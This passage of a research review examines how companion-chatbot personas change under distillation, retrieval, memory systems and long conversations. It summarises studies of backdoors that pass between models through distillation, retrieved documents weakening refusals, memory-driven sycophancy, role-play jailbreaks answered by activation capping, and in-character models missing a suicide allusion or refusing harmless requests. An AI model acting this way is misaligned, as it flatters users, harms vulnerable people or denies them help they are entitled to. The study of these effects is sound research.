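DPO therefore helped, but the choice of teacher still mattered. For Granite, DPO more than halved the gap, and the student of the harm-accepting teacher ended up far more cautious than the other student had been before DPO. SFT on safety replies made all four students much worse. They then avoided harm in less than 8% of scenarios and complied with far more harmful requests. The replies in that dataset may be at fault, but the result shows that training on data labelled as safety data doesn't always make a model safer.

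### Ten generations of owls

Vo and colleagues tested whether an inherited trait fades or builds up when each student becomes the next teacher. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5 7B to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers and repeated the process for ten generations.

The first teacher mentioned owls in every reply to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first student generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the original model never mentioned owls. These averages come from three chains of models, two of which the researchers chose because most of the teacher's output passed the filter. Some other teachers produced so little usable output that their students would have had almost no training data, so the decay rate applies to conditions that favour transfer.

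The system prompt determined whether the trait was visible. The students had trained under Qwen's default system prompt. When Vo and colleagues replaced it with one that identified the model as ChatGPT, the tenth generation mentioned owls in 3 of 180 replies. With an empty system prompt, it never mentioned them, although its activations were still shifted in the teacher's direction. Adding the tenth generation's shift to the original model's activations made the original mention owls in 18.9% of replies, even with the empty prompt.

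This matters for companion apps because each app writes its own system prompt. An inherited trait could appear in the default assistant and stay hidden in Hanne, so a test of one persona can't rule it out in the other. But the owl experiment used a harmless preference and very short answers, and a trait such as possessiveness might not fade at the same rate.

### Why conditional behaviour transfers less

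Hanne's bluntness is conditional if the model is blunt only when a prompt asks for Hanne. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler conditional behaviour, a backdoor that makes a model refuse any request containing a trigger. The teachers refused at least 98% of requests with the trigger and few without it. The students learned from 3,000 everyday questions that did not deliberately demonstrate the backdoor. The table shows how often the students refused when the trigger was a combination of common words.

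| Student | Before distillation | Trained on teacher's text | Trained to match probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 1.5% | 0% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0% | 0% | 19.0% |

If the trigger never appears, the teacher writes normal replies, so a student trained on them has no refusals to copy. But the teacher may still give the opening words of a refusal a slightly higher probability than another model would. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities exposes it to this tendency, even though the sampled text never shows it. The trigger's common words occurred separately in the training questions, which may have helped. A nonsense trigger, "BadMagic", transferred less well, though Gemma 4B still refused 41.5% of requests containing it.

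Broad knowledge did pass through text. When teachers had been trained on a science benchmark, students trained on their everyday replies gained an average of 4.8 points on it, and students trained on their number sequences gained 3.2. The number result is shaky because the smallest student also gained 2 points from a teacher that had never seen the benchmark. Most experiments used a single training run. The backdoor experiments also updated all of the students' weights, which seems to suppress subliminal learning, so the backdoor's conditional nature may not be the only reason it failed to pass through text.

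An assigned persona resembles a backdoor in that it appears only when something in the prompt triggers it. If a provider distils a new model on ordinary questions alone, the student will probably inherit more of the teacher's default persona than of the way the teacher plays Hanne. The comparison isn't exact, because a student with general role-playing skill can play a new character from her description, but it can't infer from a backdoor's trigger word that it should refuse.

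### Moving a companion to a distilled model

None of these experiments distilled a companion character such as Hanne and then measured her consistency over long conversations. The nearest evidence is indirect. For example, Oh and colleagues found slightly to moderately lower persona consistency after distilling maths solutions. The experiments on owl preferences and delivery routes show that traits can pass between models, but not whether someone who has talked to Hanne for months would still recognise her after distillation.

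For a direct test, researchers could have one teacher play Hanne and train three students, one on her replies, one on the teacher's probabilities for those replies, and one on the teacher's scores for the student's own attempts. A fourth student would learn from the same teacher's answers to ordinary questions, with no mention of Hanne. Researchers could then give all four the same character file and have them talk for many turns with partners who contradict Hanne, flatter her or ask about her brother. The conversations should also include moral choices that the file doesn't cover, because the teacher's own values are most likely to affect the replies there.

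## Experiments on retrieval and memory

An app can move Hanne's file and memories to a new model unchanged, but how well they work depends on whether the software finds the right passage and how the model uses it.

### How a retrieval-based character works

Some character files are too long to include in every prompt. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations*, describe the usual solution. Software splits the file into passages called chunks, then picks the $K$ chunks $c_i$ whose embeddings are most similar to that of the user's message $u$:

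$$C^{*}=\operatorname{TopK}_{i}\;\operatorname{sim}(u,c_i)$$

The app puts these chunks into the prompt with an instruction to answer as Hanne. The table shows two searches of her file with $K=2$ and invented similarity scores.

| User's question | Chunks the search returns | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Where did you learn to fix engines? | Her father taught her in his boatyard on Askøy | 0.82 |
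| | She services the engines of the Bergen ferries | 0.67 |
| Do you get nervous before a first date? | She was nervous before her first engine overhaul | 0.44 |
| | She pretends not to care about cinnamon buns | 0.31 |

The first search finds the answer, so Hanne can talk about her father. The file doesn't answer the second question, but the search still returns two chunks because it ranks chunks without checking whether any are relevant. Hanne may then claim that she is terrified of first dates and eats a cinnamon bun to calm down. A minimum similarity score would block weak matches like these, but also passages that reveal her character indirectly.

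A companion app also has to store what comes up in conversation. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes memory systems in which a language model extracts short statements from a finished conversation, such as "User owns a wooden sailing boat". The system stores these statements for later retrieval, and anything the model leaves out is unavailable in later conversations.

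### When the file has no answer

Park and colleagues built a dataset called CharacterRAG from Korean wiki articles about 15 fictional characters. Annotators rewrote the articles from each character's point of view and removed material that would disrupt the role, such as popularity polls. They also wrote 450 questions, 30 per character, that can be answered from the rewritten articles. The table shows how many of these questions each of three models answered correctly in character.

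| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 49.6% | 27.6% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 91.3% | 86.4% | 78.4% |
| AMADEUS, the researchers' method | 92.7% | 88.0% | 78.9% |
| CRAG, which adds web search | 70.0% | 57.8% | 28.7% |
| LightRAG, which retrieves from a graph | 48.0% | 69.6% | 68.7% |

Ordinary retrieval reduced the gap between the best and worst models from 31 percentage points to 13. This is encouraging for a companion whose provider replaces the model, although the test measured facts, not the companion's voice. AMADEUS beat ordinary retrieval by only two to seven questions out of 450.

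It helped much more with questions that the files don't answer. For example, a character called Tanjiro was asked whether he is comfortable approaching someone he is interested in, and was given a passage about hiding his excitement over a favourite food. With ordinary retrieval, he replied that approaching people comes naturally unless he is hiding his feelings, as he does in front of that food, and that his flaring nostrils give him away.

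AMADEUS tries to infer an answer from what the character has done, without training the model:

1. It sets the chunk length to that of the file's longest paragraph, overlaps neighbouring chunks by half that length, and attaches the section headings to each one.
2. A language model goes through the chunks in order of similarity and judges whether each reveals a belief or trait relevant to the question. It stops after finding two or after checking 30. If none qualifies, the software uses the most similar chunks.
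3. The model describes the character's values and traits on the basis of those chunks, and the app adds this description to the prompt.

For the question about first dates, AMADEUS might select a scene in which Hanne tells a captain he is wrong, rather than the passage about cinnamon buns. It could infer from the scene that she is direct and hard to embarrass, which is enough to answer in character.

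To test such inferences, Park and colleagues gave the characters 60 questions from the MBTI, a popular personality test with four either-or scales, and 120 Big Five questions. They compared the results with personality types chosen by thousands of online voters. With GPT-4.1, AMADEUS matched 85% of the MBTI letters, compared with 65% for ordinary retrieval. On the Big Five, the figures were 81% and 72%. Adding the three steps one at a time raised the MBTI score from 65% to 68%, then 75%, then 85%, so the last step, the written description of traits, helped most.

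GPT-4.1 could answer half the factual questions about these characters without a file. The third step may therefore draw on what the model learned in training about a famous character as well as on the passages, and that training would not help with an invented character like Hanne. The model also can't infer a missing fact, such as Hanne's favourite song, from passages that show she is blunt.

The evidence that characters invent more when the file has no answer is mostly anecdotal. A judge rated invention from 1 (least) to 10 (most). GPT-4.1 with ordinary retrieval scored 3.13 on questions that the files answer and about 2.7 on the personality questions, the opposite of what one would expect. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the personality questions have no correct answer to check against. AMADEUS lowered GPT-4.1's score on both kinds of question.

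Park and colleagues conclude that graph-based retrieval is unsuitable for characters. A graph stores links between people, places and events, so a search for Hanne's brother could also find the town he lives in. But they tested only one graph method, LightRAG, which was not designed for characters. They didn't test RoleRAG, a graph-guided method that Wang, Leung and Shen developed for roleplay in 2025, so LightRAG's poor scores are weak evidence about graphs built around a character.

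### Finding a fact and using it

When Hanne gets her own history wrong, the search may have missed the relevant passage, or the model may have failed to use it. *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) studied the second problem by putting the character description in the prompt, so no search was needed. It tested four abilities using characters from 10 English and 6 Chinese novels.

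| Ability | How the test isolates it |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | Changes the character's name, to see whether the model relies on the description or on memories of a famous name |
| Selecting | Reverses or removes the part of the description that fits the scene, to see whether the reply changes |
| Bounding | Asks about something that the character cannot know, such as a later event in the plot |
| Enacting | Has a judge rate how coherent and natural the reply is |

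GPT-4.1-mini scored the replies from 1 to 10, and the researchers adjusted its scores to match human ratings. In English, Qwen3 8B scored 8.85 for not giving away the later event but only 6.63 for how it handled the question, its lowest score. A high score for handling the question requires admitting ignorance, declining or guessing sensibly, so the low score suggests that models invent answers even without irrelevant passages to mislead them.

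Wang and colleagues also wrote MRPrompt, which organises the description by situation and instructs the model to choose the relevant part and stay within what the character knows. It raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 7.95 to 8.12, about level with the much larger GLM-4.7 using a plain description. The gain was small and uneven. In English, the score for selecting the right part of the description fell from 8.03 to 7.56, even though the prompt was designed to improve that selection.

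Irrelevant passages make the model's task harder. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) first tested whether five open models could use documents to answer 1,000 ordinary questions. The models answered 82% to 92% of the questions correctly when given the evidence they needed, but only 20% to 33% when the evidence was limited and mixed with distracting passages. An app that retrieves twenty chunks could therefore do worse than one that retrieves only the two it needs.

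A developer can tell the two failures apart by pasting the right passage into the prompt. If Hanne then answers correctly, either the search missed the passage or the app never stored the fact. If she still gets it wrong, improving the search won't help.

### What retrieved text does to refusals

Retrieved text can also weaken the default persona's refusal to help with harmful requests. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five retrieved paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models behaved markedly differently with the paragraphs, and unsafe answers generally rose sharply. Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

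Two LLM judges checked the documents. Only 5.3% of the sets contained a harmful answer, so the documents alone couldn't explain the increase. The table shows the share of unsafe replies.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
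| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Some models used harmless information in harmful ways. One turned a passage about police tracking cars by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. Others added outside information, despite an instruction to use only the documents. Gemma looked safe partly because it was bad at the task, and it refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents.

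These models were from 2024 or earlier. A passage counted as unsafe only if both judges flagged it, so some of the "safe" documents may have contained usable answers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser controlled for this by asking five other open models 346 harmful questions with no documents, with a document containing the answer, with related documents that lacked it, and with random harmless documents.

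All five models gave harmful replies most often when a document contained the answer. Related documents without the answer raised the rate well above the no-document level only for Qwen2.5 7B. In one case, that model said the documents didn't cover how to disperse a chemical agent and then explained it anyway. For Gemma, Llama and Ministral, the rate with these documents was roughly at the no-document level or lower. An and colleagues' finding therefore holds for some models, but the danger comes mainly from documents that contain the answer.

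Random documents produced the fewest harmful replies, so a longer prompt alone doesn't cause the problem. But many of the replies given with random documents were refusals for lack of information. Phi-4 had earlier refused a request as inappropriate, but with gardening documents its only stated reason was that they didn't cover the topic. A companion persona that responded to a question about self-harm by saying its notes didn't mention the method would avoid giving instructions, but it wouldn't offer any help.

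Neither study tested character files or past chats. An encyclopedia contains more dangerous facts than Hanne's file, though a store of old conversations may contain anything a user has pasted into a chat. The newer study also found that Ministral and Qwen gave more harmful replies about suicide and self-harm when a document contained the answer. This is a reason to repeat a companion app's safety tests with retrieval switched on.

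### Memories and sycophancy

Stored memories can be harmless in content and still change how a model judges a question. Bensal and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called MIST. They generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception about science, medicine or morality, then asked the model a related question. The model saw either no earlier conversation, the full conversation, or memories that one of three commercial systems had extracted from it. Their measure counts only questions that the model answers correctly without any context:

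$$\text{Sycophancy}=P(\text{answer matches the user's error}\mid\text{correct without context})$$

The table shows the results for GPT-5.2.

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

All five models tested were affected. On moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0, and Kimi K2.5 reached 69.8%. The dataset behind these questions excluded controversial norms, so there was strong agreement on the answers.

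Bensal and colleagues mainly blame memory extraction, which tends to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's objection. When the assistant criticised the claim instead of supporting it, sycophancy with Mem0 hardly changed (42.1% against 43.7%). With Zep, which retains more of what the assistant says, it fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user accepted the correction, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%. Memories could also improve answers. When the user had been right about a moral question that the model first got wrong, it switched to the correct answer in 72% to 87% of cases.

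The wording around the memories also affected sycophancy. When the model was given the full conversation, sycophancy on moral questions was 21.4% under the prompt that normally introduces memories and 12.6% under a minimal prompt. With extracted memories, the rates were 31.2% and 27.7%. The context lost in extraction seems to be the larger problem, but presenting text as a memory also appears to increase its influence on the model.

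Three changes to Mem0 reduced sycophancy on the moral questions:

| Version of Mem0 | Sycophancy | Accuracy on a separate memory test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| With a warning that memories may be wrong | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| With the assistant's messages included | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Replaced by a prose summary of both sides | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summary limited sycophancy best without losing recall, so memory doesn't have to make a model this sycophantic. The method isn't ready for a companion chatbot used for months, because it has no way to reconcile an old summary with newer information. The researchers included the assistant's messages by labelling them as the user's, so the stored memory could attribute both the misconception and its correction to the user.

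MIST is a stress test because each store held memories from one short conversation about the misconception being tested. Mem0 supplied an average of only 1.3 memories per moral question. With a store covering a year of chats about boats and family, a memory system might never retrieve the relevant opinion.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that user profiles raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average, but by only 2.4 points when 32,000 tokens of unrelated maths and science separated the profile from the question. Someone else's profile had little effect, though conversations containing personal material raised agreement slightly even when they came from a different person.

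### Stable facts and shifting judgement

The same memory store can preserve Hanne's biography but weaken her judgement. Suppose a user tells her that lying to his sister about selling the family boat is fine because it keeps the peace, and Hanne bluntly disagrees. The system records "User thinks lying to family is fine if it keeps the peace" but omits her answer. A month later, he asks whether he should tell his sister about the money. The app retrieves Hanne's job, her brother's name and the user's opinion, and she now tells him that keeping quiet is kinder.

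Hanne's biography is still correct. Comparing her new reply with her earlier one would reveal the reversal, but the memory system has discarded the earlier reply. None of these experiments assigned the answering model a character and then followed it for months, so this example extrapolates from results about ordinary assistants. A firm description of Hanne's values might make such a reversal less likely.

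Other benchmarks identify more ways memories can cause this kind of shift. *PersistBench* (2026) distinguishes between agreeing with a stored belief, flattering the user's self-image, and deferring to expertise the user has claimed. *OP-Bench* (2026), which tests for over-personalisation, adds the case where a model confirms a memory that isn't in its store. If the user insists that Hanne once approved of the lie, she may agree that she did, and the app may then store her agreement as a fact.

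### Whether post-training changes the effect

Results differ widely between models, which suggests that training matters. The matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked memory profiles to more agreement in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because Scout was bad at building profiles from conversations. Its apparent restraint may therefore be a lack of skill, as with Gemma's refusals. The models also differ in size, data and base model, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of post-training.

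An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't carry over to retrieval because it rarely includes summarising documents. Zephyr is a rough test of this, since its makers fine-tuned it from a Mistral model and removed the safety alignment. Zephyr was already unsafe without documents, and adding safe documents made no clear difference, while the same change made both versions of Mistral in the study much less safe. That fits the idea that retrieval bypasses safety training, although Zephyr's training also differed from Mistral's in other ways.

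Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained models on different rubrics but tested them without user profiles. They tested profiles only on other, finished models. Bensal and colleagues varied the memory system and used finished models. None of these studies trains one base model in two ways and tests both versions with and without memories, so a developer who trains Hanne's model to be warmer can't assume that a memory system tested with the old model will have the same effect on the new one.

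## Tests of released models in long conversations

People who use companion chatbots talk to released models, often for much longer than a typical test lasts. Researchers have therefore tested released models in long conversations, some over 100 rounds (a round is one user message and one reply). Models assigned a character gradually revert to the default assistant persona. Models can also drift from the default persona, but in different kinds of conversation.

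### Eight characters over a hundred rounds

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues ran the longest of these tests in *Persistent Personas?* (2025), which appeared at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026. They tested two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, along with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the conceited hunter Gaston and the computer HAL 9000. The system message described the character and told the model not to reveal that it was an AI. For comparison, each model also had the same conversations without a character.

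In interview dialogues, the user asked about the character's childhood, work and hopes. In task dialogues, the user asked questions that real people had put to chatbots, such as a request for a shortbread recipe. The researchers fixed the user's messages in advance, which made the conversations less natural but prevented the user's reactions from causing the character to drift.

They then cut each finished conversation at ten points, from no history to the full history, and asked the same test questions after each cut. If Hanne describes her job well with no history and badly after 90 rounds of recipes, the history caused the decline. An LLM judge scored most of the answers.

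| What the tests measured | After interview questions | After tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of the replies within the conversation | Fell, significantly only in the last rounds | Fell from about round 7 and never recovered |
| Answers about the character's own past and expertise | Got worse | Got worse by a similar amount |
| Big Five traits | Moved towards the default's | Moved further towards the default's |
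| Answers to general requests | Improved towards the default's level | Improved, then got worse |
| Refusals of harmful requests | Rose | Rose less |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Rose | Fell |

The persona declined faster in task dialogues even when the researchers compared conversations with equal numbers of tokens, so longer text didn't cause the difference. But the difference showed up mainly in replies to tasks. When the test questions were about the character's own life, the persona declined by a similar amount after both kinds of conversation. If this holds for Hanne, her replies may become less and less in character as a user asks her for recipes all evening, then partly recover when the user asks about the ferries.

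### Fading into the default

Luz de Araujo and colleagues examined whether characters that fade become incoherent or turn into somebody else. They used a tool that finds sets of words that distinguish two groups of texts. One set for Gaston was "Gaston" and "fights", from his catchphrase, and one for the default persona was "As an AI". As the conversations went on, the characters' sets became rarer and the default persona's became more common. With the full conversation history, the tool found 41% fewer sets separating the characters from the default persona than with no history (95% confidence interval 37% to 46%).

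Larger models generally lost less fidelity than smaller ones from the same family, but even the largest lost a significant amount. The overall estimate of the effect of size is harder to interpret because it puts Gemini in its own size class, and so mixes the effect of size with differences between companies.

At the start of conversations, models also followed general instructions less well in character than as the default assistant, and the gap narrowed as the character faded. However, the scoring behind this result is weak. When one of the researchers checked 50 of the judge's verdicts on general requests, agreement between the researcher and the judge was barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.12), partly because both answers were often equally good. Agreement on refusals was nearly perfect, at 0.96.

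### Refusals in character

The safety results are therefore better measured than most of the others. They come from XSTest, which mixes harmful questions with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python script. At the start, the characters answered more of the harmful questions than the default persona did and also refused more of the harmless ones.

Refusals of harmful questions then rose towards the default's level. With no conversation history, Gemma 3 27B playing the vampire Lestat answered a question about killing someone painfully. After 102 rounds of interview questions, it refused outright because it had stopped playing the character.

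The rise in refusals of harmless questions during interviews is harder to explain this way. The characters already refused more of these questions than the default did, so a return to the default should have lowered the number. After a long interview, Gemma playing the witch Mary Sibley wouldn't say how to stage a massacre for a television show, although it had answered at the start. That refusal sounds like an overcautious assistant, but Gemini playing Juno, a sarcastic teenager, refused to give Minnie Mouse's address by saying that she wasn't a Disney character's personal assistant. The judge counted any explicit refusal, even one in the character's voice, so some of the increase may come from models playing their characters well.

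### The assistant as a direction

That comparison used the default persona as a fixed reference, but the default persona can also shift. *The Assistant Axis* measured this inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). The researchers had each model answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, from consultants and reviewers to ghosts and leviathans. They then averaged the activations for each character, using only replies in which the model had taken on the role.

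They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters to helpful professional ones, and the default assistant was close to the professional end. On the other leading directions, the assistant was somewhere in the middle. The researchers calculated the axis $v$ like a persona vector, by subtracting the average activations for the roles the model fully played from the assistant's average activations.

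Pushing activations away from the assistant end changed the model's stated identity. Qwen, told to act as an economist, normally named Alibaba as its developer, but with a push it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Stronger pushes made Llama and Gemma produce mystical, theatrical prose.

A reply's position on this axis shows how assistant-like it is, but not which other character is speaking. An angel and a demon, for example, are about equally far from the assistant. In Qwen, a separate direction seems to run from empathetic to blunt roles, so Hanne could lose her bluntness without moving much along this axis.

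### Conversations that move the assistant

To see when the default persona slips, the researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models had no system prompt and so no assigned character. Their activations stayed in the assistant's range when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved well away from it when the user talked about emotional problems, as in therapy, or questioned the model about its own consciousness. This pattern appeared in all three models with all three simulated users.

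| Messages that kept the model near the assistant | Messages that moved it away |
|---|---|
| Requests for a limited task, such as a checklist | Pressure to reflect on its own workings |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what it experiences |
| Editing a text | Requests to write in a particular voice |
| Practical how-to questions | Emotional disclosures by a vulnerable user |

The user's latest message predicted much of the reply's position on the axis ($R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77), but very little of the change from the previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10). A steady slide may therefore occur mostly because users' messages become steadily more emotional, rather than because the model changes with time. It is less certain why emotional messages have this effect. One plausible reason is that assistant training contains many more coding questions than personal confessions, while the human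 writing used in pretraining contains many confidants who are nothing like an assistant.

Moving away from the assistant persona makes harm more likely, though it doesn't always lead to it. The researchers gave Qwen a role in one turn and a harmful request in the next. The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the model complied with the request. When the first reply was close to that persona, the model almost never complied. Across the models, the correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52.

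The published conversations include examples of this in a companion. In one, a user who was withdrawing from other people confided in Qwen, which promised to be with them forever and missed a possible allusion to suicide. In another, a user's family was worried about them, and Qwen assured the user that they weren't losing touch with reality. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often such replies occur.

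### Limiting the activations

*The Assistant Axis* also proposes a remedy called activation capping. While the model writes, software checks how far the activations $h$ point in the assistant's direction $v$. If the value falls below a threshold $\tau$, the software raises it to the threshold:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

If $v$ has length 1 and the threshold is 5, a value of 6 stays the same and a value of 3 rises to 5. The researchers set the threshold near the assistant's typical value and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

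The researchers tested capping on jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. These told the model to play a character who would help with harmful requests. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without an overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. That is a large reduction for a method that needs no retraining. But without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 88% of the time across the three models, so a model that started at 80% would still comply about a third of the time. The researchers picked the best setting by its results on these tests, and other settings reduced ability somewhat.

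In replays of the worrying conversations, the capped models stayed supportive but suggested contact with other people. The replays used the same user messages as before, so the replies can be compared directly, but they don't show how a user would have responded to the better replies.

None of the four ability tests measured how well the model plays an assigned character. Weaker role-play is the most likely drawback for a companion, because capping pulls every reply towards the assistant, and traits such as *sarcastic* and *irreverent* tend to lie in the opposite direction. In at least one example, Qwen still took on a role with capping, playing an information broker but suggesting legal alternatives. Hanne might similarly keep her job but become less sarcastic or irreverent. Capping also requires access to the model's activations, which an app that rents a model from another company usually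 doesn't have.

### How characters can return to a default that slips

Assigned characters drift towards the default assistant persona, and the default assistant can also drift away from that persona. These findings are compatible because the starting points and the conversations differed. A character starts away from the default, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues mostly gave it ordinary questions. The default assistant starts near one end of the axis, so any large movement has to be away from that end, and the messages that produced such movement were emotional or philosophical.

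In one conversation in *The Assistant Axis*, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker who helped with insider trading, which moved it far from its default assistant persona. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, including how a hobby trader should do research. These tasks gradually brought Qwen back to the assistant's range, much as they did with Lestat and Gaston. In half of the repeated runs, Qwen then refused a request for a fake passport.

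For Hanne, the type of conversation may therefore matter as much as its length. A long series of technical questions would probably make her sound more like an assistant. A user's account of a painful divorce might make her sound less like both her description and an assistant. The second prediction is untested because the interviews and tasks contained little emotional disclosure, and the therapy conversations had no assigned characters.

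### Fading attention and other explanations

The best-known explanation for drift is that the model's attention to its instructions declines as the conversation goes on. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a model talk to each other for eight rounds with different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French". At each round, they asked a test question and used a program to check whether the reply still followed the instruction. Llama 2 70B followed its own instruction less and less and began to follow its partner's.

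When a model writes a token, each of its attention heads divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens so far. If a head gives token $i$ the weight $\alpha_{t,i}$ at step $t$, the share going to a system prompt of $n$ tokens is

$$\pi(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_{t,i}$$

If an attention head spread its weight evenly, a 200-token description of Hanne would get 20% of it after 1,000 tokens and 5% after 4,000. In the head that the researchers plotted, the share instead stayed nearly constant within a reply and dropped sharply from one round to the next. They suggest this happens because a model's own words resemble what it has already processed, while its partner's words bring in something new.

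This evidence shows only that attention to the system prompt and obedience to it fall together. The plotted attention head also comes from a much smaller model, Llama 2 7B. Li and colleagues report that increasing attention to the system prompt gave a better balance of stability and performance than two other remedies. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because extra attention could help even if something else caused the drift.

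Fading attention also can't explain what the model does once the instruction loses its influence, or why the default assistant persona drifts in conversations that had no system prompt.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that a growing conversation dilutes the character's description, so the model falls back on what it learned in training. That would explain why characters drift toward the model's default persona. If they are right, characters close to the default should also drift less. This fits earlier research on simulated students, in which those with mild or no symptoms of ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) hardly drifted, while those with stronger symptoms did. But students with few symptoms also had fewer to lose, which may explain the difference.

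Sycophancy better explains the conversation about consciousness, where Qwen came to agree with everything the user wanted to believe. It fits the 100-round tests less well, because their fixed questions gave the model few opinions to agree with. Dilution and training habits together seem to best explain how an assigned character fades, while the user's messages seem to matter more when the default persona slips. No experiment has yet separated these causes.

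### Reminding a model of its character

If a model loses track of its persona description, reminding it should help. Leins, Haase and colleagues tested this in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* in September 2026 with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with strong or moderate ADHD symptoms who tells a friend about school. The researchers ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, 14 of them from the student.

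After every four messages, the same four models rated how strongly the student's latest messages showed 18 symptoms, giving a total score between 0 and 54. There were three kinds of reminder: two sentences telling the model to remember its persona, the full description again, or a new instruction about the symptoms that had become too weak or too strong. The first two kinds came either on a fixed schedule or when the score had changed by a set amount. Each reminder was visible to the model for only one reply.

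| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, after detected drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, after detected drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| New instruction, after detected drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

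Every reminder reduced the drift, but none stopped it. The percentages cover only the decline after the second rating, and no reminder could have an effect before then. Scores had already dropped considerably by that point, so the student with the new instructions still lost almost 8 points in total.

Sending reminders only when drift was detected was not consistently better than sending them on a fixed schedule. The drift threshold was so easy to cross that the models typically received four or five standard reminders, compared with three on the schedule. A less sensitive trigger might have led to fewer reminders. Repeating the full description worked somewhat better than the two-sentence reminder, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers analysed strong and moderate symptoms separately.

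The success of the new instructions suggests that forgetting is only part of the problem. A model may still have Hanne's description available but fail to connect it to a question about insurance. An instruction to be more impatient with the paperwork would make that connection explicit. Leins and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models kept giving stable answers to direct questions about their persona but showed it less and less in open conversation.

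But the 87% probably overstates the benefit. The instructions used the same 18 symptoms as the final score, so they gave the model hints about the test. They also steered the student back to her first score, even if that first performance was poor. The drop without reminders may be partly misleading too, since a student who has already described losing her homework has less reason to mention it again an hour later. No human raters checked whether the later messages still sounded like the same student.

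Repeating Hanne's description every few rounds is an easy first step for an app that can't access the model's weights. It will do little for the other problem, drift in the default assistant persona, because that persona has no description to repeat.

### Model-specific end points

The default that models fall back to also differs from model to model. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with another model. An attractor is a state that a system settles into from many starting points. Debates between copies started out alike but ended in different regions of an embedding space, depending on the model. The regions remained distinct when the researchers stopped assigning sides and told both copies to discuss the topic.

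When two different models talked, each usually ended up closer to where the other would have gone. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the end points of models A and B when each talks to itself, and $m_A$ the end point of A when it talks to B. The pull on A is then

$$\alpha=\frac{(m_A-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means B didn't pull A towards B's end point, and a value of 1 means B pulled A all the way there. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the hardest to move, with an average of 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano was the easiest, with 0.67. The figure for GPT-4.1 nano is less reliable because the published list of pairs includes that model only once.

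Models also picked up their partners' conversational styles. Claude Haiku's partners commented more on the conversation itself, and the partners of GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering. Ko and Geiping describe a more extreme case from Anthropic's tests. When Claude Opus 4 talked to itself, over 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols.

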